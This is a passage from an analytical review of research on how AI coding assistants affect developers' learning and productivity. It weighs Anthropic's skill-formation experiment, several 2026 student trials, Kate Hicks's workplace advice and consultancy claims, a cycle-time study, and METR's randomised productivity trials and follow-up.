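Anthropic reports average scores of 50% with the assistant and 67% without it. The paper also gives the difference as 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points than 17. The effect was fairly large, at 0.74 standard deviations. The assistant saved about two minutes on average, which could be due to chance, although four people without it ran out of time on the second task and nobody with it did.

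The largest gap was on debugging questions. The typical participant without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for those who had the assistant. Shen and Tamkin think resolving those errors taught people how the library worked. This is close to what Hicks would predict, since developers who run into fewer errors get less practice resolving them.

Shen and Tamkin then watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI users into six groups.

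| How participants used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only conceptual questions | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
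| Had it repeatedly debug or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The twelve people in the top three rows averaged about 69%, close to the score of those who worked without AI. So people can use AI and still learn, as Hicks argues. But the participants chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked good questions may have already been more curious or better prepared, and the 86% comes from only two people. The table is a good source of remedies to try, but it is weak evidence that any of them would work for someone else.

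Another comparison in the recordings suggests that slowing down isn't enough by itself to help people learn. People who retyped the assistant's code scored about the same as people who pasted it. Retyping takes time, but it doesn't require anyone to work anything out.

### What newer trials add

Shen and Tamkin used a chat assistant and expected agents to be worse for learning. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested an agent in *(Im)Paired Programming*. They asked 54 computer science students to build a web game and randomly gave each student either an agent that edited their code or a chatbot that offered only general snippets of up to five lines. The students with the agent built more accurate games in less time, but understood their own code much less well. When they later had to extend their games without the agent, they did slightly better, but only because they started from more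 complete games. After the researchers adjusted for that, they did worse.

Both groups in that experiment had AI, so the result supports Hicks's view that a tool's design affects how much people learn from it. The restricted chatbot also made the work slower and less accurate, and students preferred the agent even though they felt they understood less.

*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (Bergh and Vassar, 2026) compared ChatGPT with ordinary web search among 55 students. The ChatGPT users scored 89% on the programming tasks, against 69% for the web search group, but recalled less about them immediately afterwards (41% against 53%) and two days later (39% against 52%). Both groups forgot very little between the tests, so the ChatGPT users had evidently learned less to begin with. They also regarded only 45% of the code as their own, compared with 81% in the web search group,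 which is relevant to the worries about identity that Hicks describes.

In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) studied 35 participants, including more experienced people. They planted errors for participants to find in code they had just written or generated with AI. On average, participants finished the search 20% faster in code they had written themselves and found 11% more of the errors. Those who relied heavily on the AI and engaged little with the task understood the code significantly less well.

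Some results are more favourable to AI. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026), people answered four questions about pieces of code, and their average score was almost the same with AI (3.22) as without it (3.23). Their task was to understand the code, which may have kept them from leaving the thinking to AI. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews a trial by Contractor and Reyes in which 211 people, some of whom had been given access to an AI assistant, took a supervised test without it. Access raised scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. The gain was concentrated among people who had asked for explanations. The same review covers a set of trials with 1,222 participants in which AI harmed later unaided work, mainly among those who had asked for solutions instead of hints.

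Together, these trials support fairly well Hicks's view that finishing a task with AI is a poor sign of having learned from it, and that learning suffers most when people leave the thinking to the AI. They support her remedy only indirectly, because in most of them the participants chose whether to ask for explanations.

*AI Cosmos* (2026), a preregistered trial with 54 learners, comes closest to testing the remedy. One group used a coding workbench built around practice, another used a plain chatbot, and a third used a chatbot set up as a teacher. Everyone then solved a final problem alone, and the workbench group improved most. The size of the benefit is uncertain because each group had only 17 to 19 people, and the workbench differs from Hicks's skill in many ways. *Bridging GenAI policy and practice* (2026) offers some hope for light reminders like hers. Students who read two sentences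 about treating AI as a tutor still wrote somewhat more learning-oriented prompts six weeks later, though the researchers did not measure the students' programming. No published trial appears to have compared developers using Hicks's skill with developers using the same agent without it.

### Whether juniors will ever learn to debug

The Next Web's *Never-skilling* distinguishes deskilling, in which an expert stops practising and gets worse, from never-skilling, in which a novice never gets good. The article presents Shen and Tamkin's experiment as the sharpest evidence for never-skilling and, like Anthropic's own summary, describes the participants as mostly junior. According to the paper, though, more than half had been coding for at least seven years, and only four had three years' experience or less. Participants given AI scored lower at every level of experience, so the experiment suggests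 that experienced developers also learn less about a new library when they use AI. It can't show what happens to beginners over a career. It also didn't measure deskilling, because none of the participants already knew Trio, the library they were tested on.

Balepur and colleagues provide better evidence for Hicks's warning. When students used an agent to build games, those who knew little about web programming produced work as accurate as those who knew a lot, but they understood it less well. A manager who looked only at the finished games would not have seen this difference.

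In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) similarly argues that two programmers can produce the same work with AI while only one gains skill. Yao studied the records of 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming site, from 2018 to 2025. The results are consistent with the idea that supervised contests that ban AI select for people who use it to add to their practice and screen out those who use it to replace practice. The data are observational, and elite competitors are not typical developers, but few companies give their developers a comparable test.

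How much this will matter depends on what developers still have to do themselves. Shen and Tamkin expect remembering syntax to become less important than designing systems, and agents now find and fix many bugs without help. People will tend to be left with the bugs that agents couldn't fix, so a mid-level engineer who has never traced a bug alone would have to start with the hardest ones.

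## Advice to engineering leaders, and how well it has been tested

Whether Ruth learns to trace bugs is partly up to her manager, who decides if an afternoon spent on one counts as work. Hicks's advice to engineering leaders is largely about making it count. She tells them to:

- give whole teams access to AI tools, with clear rules for using them;
- make time for learning during the working day;
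- let developers help choose the tools and what the company measures;
- talk openly about what people fear;
- look for problems in how the organisation works instead of ranking individuals.

Her former lab set out much of this in Pluralsight's *AI in Software Development* (2024), which describes a toolkit for companies adopting generative AI. The lab recommends introducing the tools to a whole team at once, so that developers can compare what they find and report it to the company. It also advises leaders to say which tools they recommend, what security practices to follow and which decisions teams can make for themselves, because developers may otherwise worry about breaking a rule. Access was a problem when the lab tried out the toolkit, and 44% of participating developers said that they and their teammates did not use AI tools. Access is less of a problem now that agents are common, but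 rules matter more, since an agent can change files and run commands by itself.

Leaders may not think they need the advice, since 88% of the managers Hicks surveyed thought their organisations valued technical effort, compared with about 24% of developers. These managers were pushing for changes in how their teams learned when she studied them, so they had probably thought about the subject more than most managers. If a manager like Ruth's believes the company already values the afternoon she spent on the bug, he has no reason to change anything until he asks whether she agrees.

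### The 90-minute pre-mortem

Software teams often hold a post-mortem to work out why something failed. Hicks's lab adapted the pre-mortem, a meeting in which a team imagines that a plan has failed, then works out how to prevent it. The lab's version takes 90 minutes and has three steps:

1. The team imagines that a year has passed and that adopting AI has gone as badly as it could for them, their team or their company.
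2. They work out how that could have happened.
3. They choose the outcome with the highest stakes and agree on what each person, the team and the company will do now to prevent it.

Ruth's team might imagine that an agent tidying the database removes the rule against duplicate payments, and the shop charges hundreds of customers twice. This could happen because nobody remembers what the rule is for and reviewers approve anything that passes the tests. To prevent this, Ruth could write a test that sends the same payment twice, the team could agree that someone must be able to explain every change to the payments table, and the company could stop counting how many fixes each developer ships. Ending the count would probably need approval from someone outside the meeting.

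The format lets Ruth raise a fear as part of planning without having to say she is afraid. But in a contest culture, people might still mention only the technical risks that are safe to talk about.

The lab tried the pre-mortem with three teams at Pluralsight, 32 people in all, and surveyed them before and after. Their ratings of learning culture rose by 0.27 points and their ratings of belonging by 0.44 points. AI skill threat fell, but not by a statistically significant amount. Pluralsight concludes that discussing anxieties can reduce them over time, but this result is too weak to support that.

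The rises are also hard to interpret because the pilot had no control group. People who have just spent 90 minutes talking frankly may feel closer to their colleagues whatever they talked about. Four other teams wanted to take part but couldn't fit the meeting into their end-of-year schedules. If they had answered both surveys anyway, the lab would have had a rough comparison with very little extra work. The three teams that took part started near the top of the scale for learning culture and belonging, so the pilot also provides little evidence about the teams that most need help.

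The lab warns that anxiety sometimes rises just after such a meeting, which clinical scientists call an "early spike", and that this can lead to better results later. That may be true, but if a fall in anxiety counts as success and a rise counts as an early spike, neither can be evidence against the pre-mortem. The lab could avoid this by deciding in advance when the spike should be over and repeating the survey then.

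The pre-mortem was more clearly useful for finding out what worried people. Developers feared that AI would add bugs and complexity, that hype would lead to unrealistic expectations and job losses, and that coding would stop being a creative craft. They also worried about patchy access to the tools and didn't know which new skills they would need. A manager can act on several of these worries within a week, whether or not anyone's threat score changes.

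### Where the consultancy's percentages come from

Hicks makes much larger claims on the Catharsis website. She advertises a 25–30% difference in team effectiveness for teams that invest in a shared learning culture, and claims that "evidence-based behavioral interventions" reduce both code review anxiety and AI skill threat by 40–50%.

The 25% effectiveness figure comes from a survey in *The New Developer*. The survey compared developers who described their teams' learning cultures more and less favourably, but did not test what happens when a team invests in its learning culture. Biberovic's *Tokens and PR velocity won't tell you if your AI investment is paying off* reports a talk in which Hicks said she had since found the same correlation at several engineering organisations, and had also found that teams had to pass a threshold of learning culture to reach the highest level of effectiveness.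 Finding the correlation again makes it less likely to be a fluke, but a company still can't assume that a better learning culture will make its teams 25% more effective.

The figure for AI skill threat appears to come from the same survey, in which the threat was about half as common in cultures of learning and belonging as in contest cultures. Those developers had not been given an intervention, so Hicks should not advertise the figure as the result of one. The pre-mortem pilot comes closest to testing an intervention, and it found no significant reduction.

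Hicks has much better evidence on code review anxiety, the fear of judgment that some developers feel when they review a colleague's code or a colleague reviews theirs. Lee and Hicks (2024) published their study, *Understanding and effectively mitigating code review anxiety*, in *Empirical Software Engineering*. They gave developers a single workshop, based on cognitive behavioural therapy, on how to notice their anxiety, calm its physical symptoms, question their negative thoughts and stop avoiding reviews (Lee, 2024, *Using Clinical Science to Tackle Code Review Anxiety*). Suppose a reviewer leaves Ruth a long comment and she thinks, "He wishes they had never hired me." In the workshop, she would learn to ask whether she is certain of that and whether she would hold anyone else to the same standard.

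In *Understanding and Mitigating Code Review Anxiety*, Lee and Hicks (2024) tested the workshop in a randomised trial with 59 developers who had code review anxiety. The comparison group was on a waiting list. The developers who took the workshop had a larger drop in anxiety and gained more confidence that they could manage it. They also became more self-compassionate. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the groups differed much to begin with, but people on a waiting list know they haven't had the help yet, which could affect how they rate their anxiety.

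The trial therefore supports the claim that an intervention can reduce code review anxiety, though it tested individual developers rather than teams. The size of the reduction is less clear, because neither Lee's slides nor the introduction to the workbook that the Developer Success Lab based on the workshop gives a percentage. The meaning of a percentage would also depend on how Hicks calculated it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that average anxiety falls from 50 to 30 among developers who take the workshop and from 50 to 40 among those on the waiting list. The workshop group's anxiety has fallen by 40%, but half of that fall would have happened without the workshop.

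The website also states that code review anxiety "drives a 40% increase" in avoidance of technical problem solving. This may come from a coefficient of 0.42 in the model of anxiety on Lee's slides. If so, it is a mistake, because a standardised coefficient of 0.42 means that people one standard deviation higher on one measure tend to be 0.42 standard deviations higher on another, not 40% higher.

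### Measuring what AI is worth

In February 2026 Hicks published the essay "How Not to Measure the ROI from AI in Your Software Organization". On the Catharsis website, she argues that the real return on investment (ROI) comes from developers using the tools to take on more complex work and do it better, not from producing more code faster. She says leaders therefore need to know what happens to people's abilities when AI changes their work.

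She made a similar case in the talk Biberovic attended, using the history of electricity in rural America. Large power companies sometimes ran a single wire through a region, perhaps just to a light in a shed, to claim the territory and keep out local co-operatives. The government counted places with a line as electrified, so its figures rose where companies were blocking access. Hicks thinks many engineering organisations now measure AI in much the same way.

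Her remedy is for leaders to write down a "change theory", a causal account of how an action should lead to a result, before they choose any measures. Suppose Ruth's company buys a coding agent and the number of pull requests, or proposed changes to the code, doubles in a month. Hicks identifies three common mistakes in reading such a number:

- It treats developers as interchangeable, when Ruth may use the agent for payments code and a colleague for throwaway scripts.
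- The rise may not last. Hicks cites research on open-source projects in which early jumps in the volume of code often settled into a different pattern within weeks.
- Counting each person's output misses what happens between people. If one senior engineer has to review twice as many changes, the team may be no faster.

Hicks advises leaders to look for a few things they can change or obstacles they can remove, and for shared outcomes they can follow over time, rather than measure everything. They could start by asking developers whether the company treats learning as legitimate work, rather than by counting the tokens (units of text) the AI processes.

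Ruth's manager could learn from that question why nobody asks for help, but not whether the agent is worth its price, since a team with an excellent learning culture could still be overpaying for its tools. To find out, the company would need to measure the agent's cost and the shared outcomes on Hicks's list, such as whether fewer customers are charged twice. Her own theory of change, in which a better learning culture makes teams more effective, also needs the kind of test she recommends to others.

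### Cycle time and the "10x engineer"

Hicks's warning about individual metrics has firmer support from a study she supervised at Pluralsight. In *No Silver Bullets*, Flournoy, Lee and Wu (2025) analysed cycle time, the time between opening and closing a ticket (a record of a piece of work). They had 55,619 observations of 11,398 people at 216 organisations in 2022. Each observation was one person's median cycle time for the tickets opened in one month.

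Several practices that managers recommend were associated with shorter cycle times, but the differences were small. One more day of coding per week was associated with a cycle time about two days shorter, compared with a median of 13 days. People with more collaborators on their pull requests also closed tickets faster. More comments on pull requests were associated with longer cycle times, perhaps because harder problems need more discussion.

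Comparing different people gave very different results from comparing one person's months across the year. People whose work included a larger share of bug fixes over the year tended to have longer cycle times. But in months when a person had more bug fixes than usual, their cycle time tended to be shorter. A manager who mixed up the two comparisons could draw the wrong conclusion about both.

Each person's cycle time also varied so much from month to month that one month was a poor guide to the next. A manager therefore can't tell from one slow month whether someone is a slow developer. Flournoy and colleagues recommend looking at longer periods and at the team's circumstances before praising or blaming anyone.

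They also call the "10x engineer", a developer ten times as productive as others, an industry myth. They trace it to a 1968 study of twelve programmers, but its results did not hold up in larger studies. This is a good reason to doubt the number ten, but their own data can't rule out exceptional developers. If anything, the lasting differences they found between individuals were large, with a standard deviation of about 0.65 within organisations, compared with 0.47 between organisations, on the logarithmic scale of their model.

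If individual differences follow the normal distribution that the model assumes, the 5th and 95th percentiles are 3.29 standard deviations apart. A person at the slow end of that range therefore takes about eight times as long (e^(3.29 × 0.65)) to close a typical ticket as a person at the fast end in the same organisation.

That doesn't make the faster person eight times as good. The slower one may be the expert who gets the worst bugs, or may spend half the week helping colleagues. Cycle time also doesn't measure the quality of the work. The data can't separate talent from the kind of work people do, so they support Hicks's advice not to rank developers by cycle time, but they don't show that developers are about equally capable. They also come from 2022, so they can't show how AI agents affect any of this.

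### METR's trial and Hicks's critique

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, made the best-known attempt to measure how AI affects developers' speed. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers to work on 246 real tasks in large open-source projects, which they had worked on for five years on average. The developers listed the tasks themselves, and the researchers randomly decided for each one whether the developer could use AI. Most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which newer models have long since overtaken.

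Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had saved them 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

Hicks published a long critique that July. She admired the recruitment and the use of real work, but thought the result was too fragile for the headlines it received. Her main objections were about the design:

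- Developers could choose how much AI to use, and with which tool, so "AI" meant different things on different tasks.
- They also chose the order of their tasks. If working with AI tired them or changed how they read their code, the effects could carry over to the next task without AI.
- Only 44% had used Cursor before.
- Nobody did the same task both with and without AI, and sixteen people are too few to represent developers in general.

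For these reasons Hicks preferred to call it a field study, although she acknowledged that well-informed people disagreed. Her point about the order of tasks is a good one, and Becker and colleagues list it as a possible source of bias with an unclear effect. The differences between tasks are less of a problem than she suggests. Because the researchers assigned tasks at random, harder ones were about equally likely to fall in either condition, so the differences make the estimate less precise but don't bias it. Inexperience with Cursor doesn't explain the result well, since Becker and colleagues found a similar slowdown among developers who had used it before.

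Hicks also questioned the finding that developers misjudged AI's effect. The developers forecast times for every task but gave only one overall estimate at the end, and METR had told them that the study was about speedup, which may have encouraged them to report a speedup. She pointed out that they predicted which tasks would take longest about as well with AI as without it (correlations of 0.64 and 0.59). This shows that they could judge the relative size of tasks, but they could still have been wrong about whether AI made the work quicker.

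She also noted that the slowdown was no longer clear in some subsets of the tasks, such as those new to the developer. This fits Becker and colleagues' view that AI helps less with code people already know. But a subset has fewer tasks and so a wider margin of error, and they warned that they had too little data to compare subsets reliably.

*No Satisfaction* (2025), a post on a programmer's blog, endorsed the critique and called for a workshop to teach programmers how to run trustworthy experiments on language models. One of the 16 developers in the study started a separate discussion, *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, and described holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. A study author replied there that the team did "not claim that AI broadly slows down programmers", and that the public reaction had been more nuanced than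 expected. Hicks was more critical of the coverage. For example, she objected to a claim that experienced developers were getting no benefit from AI, because the paper quoted some of them describing benefits.

### METR's follow-up

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first study, and more than 800 tasks. In February, METR (2026) estimated that tasks took the returning developers 18% less time when they could use AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new developers 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more), but both intervals include no effect.

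METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and 30–50% of participants said they had held back tasks for the same reason. So the experiment missed many of the people and tasks that AI was likely to help most. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have put people off. Some participants ran several agents at once or did other work while an agent was running, so they had trouble saying how long any one task took.

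Some of METR's findings support Hicks's broader argument that time is a poor measure of productivity. Developers told METR that they chose different kinds of tasks when they had agents, and that the quality of the finished work sometimes differed. A developer might work the same hours but produce better tests, or build something she would never have attempted without an agent, and comparing task times would miss both.

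METR is now considering running shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay, giving everyone fixed tasks, or assigning each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI. Hicks had suggested something similar to the last two, with people trained to use one tool and then tested on the same problems. But assigning each developer to one condition makes it even harder to recruit people who don't want to give up AI, and it requires more participants to detect the same effect.

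Surveys are easier to run but again rely on self-reports, which can be inaccurate. In a May 2026 survey by METR (2026), participants typically said that AI made them three times as fast and increased the value of their work by a factor of 1.4 to 2. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of value of any group. METR thinks this may be because they remembered how wrong the developers in the first trial had been.
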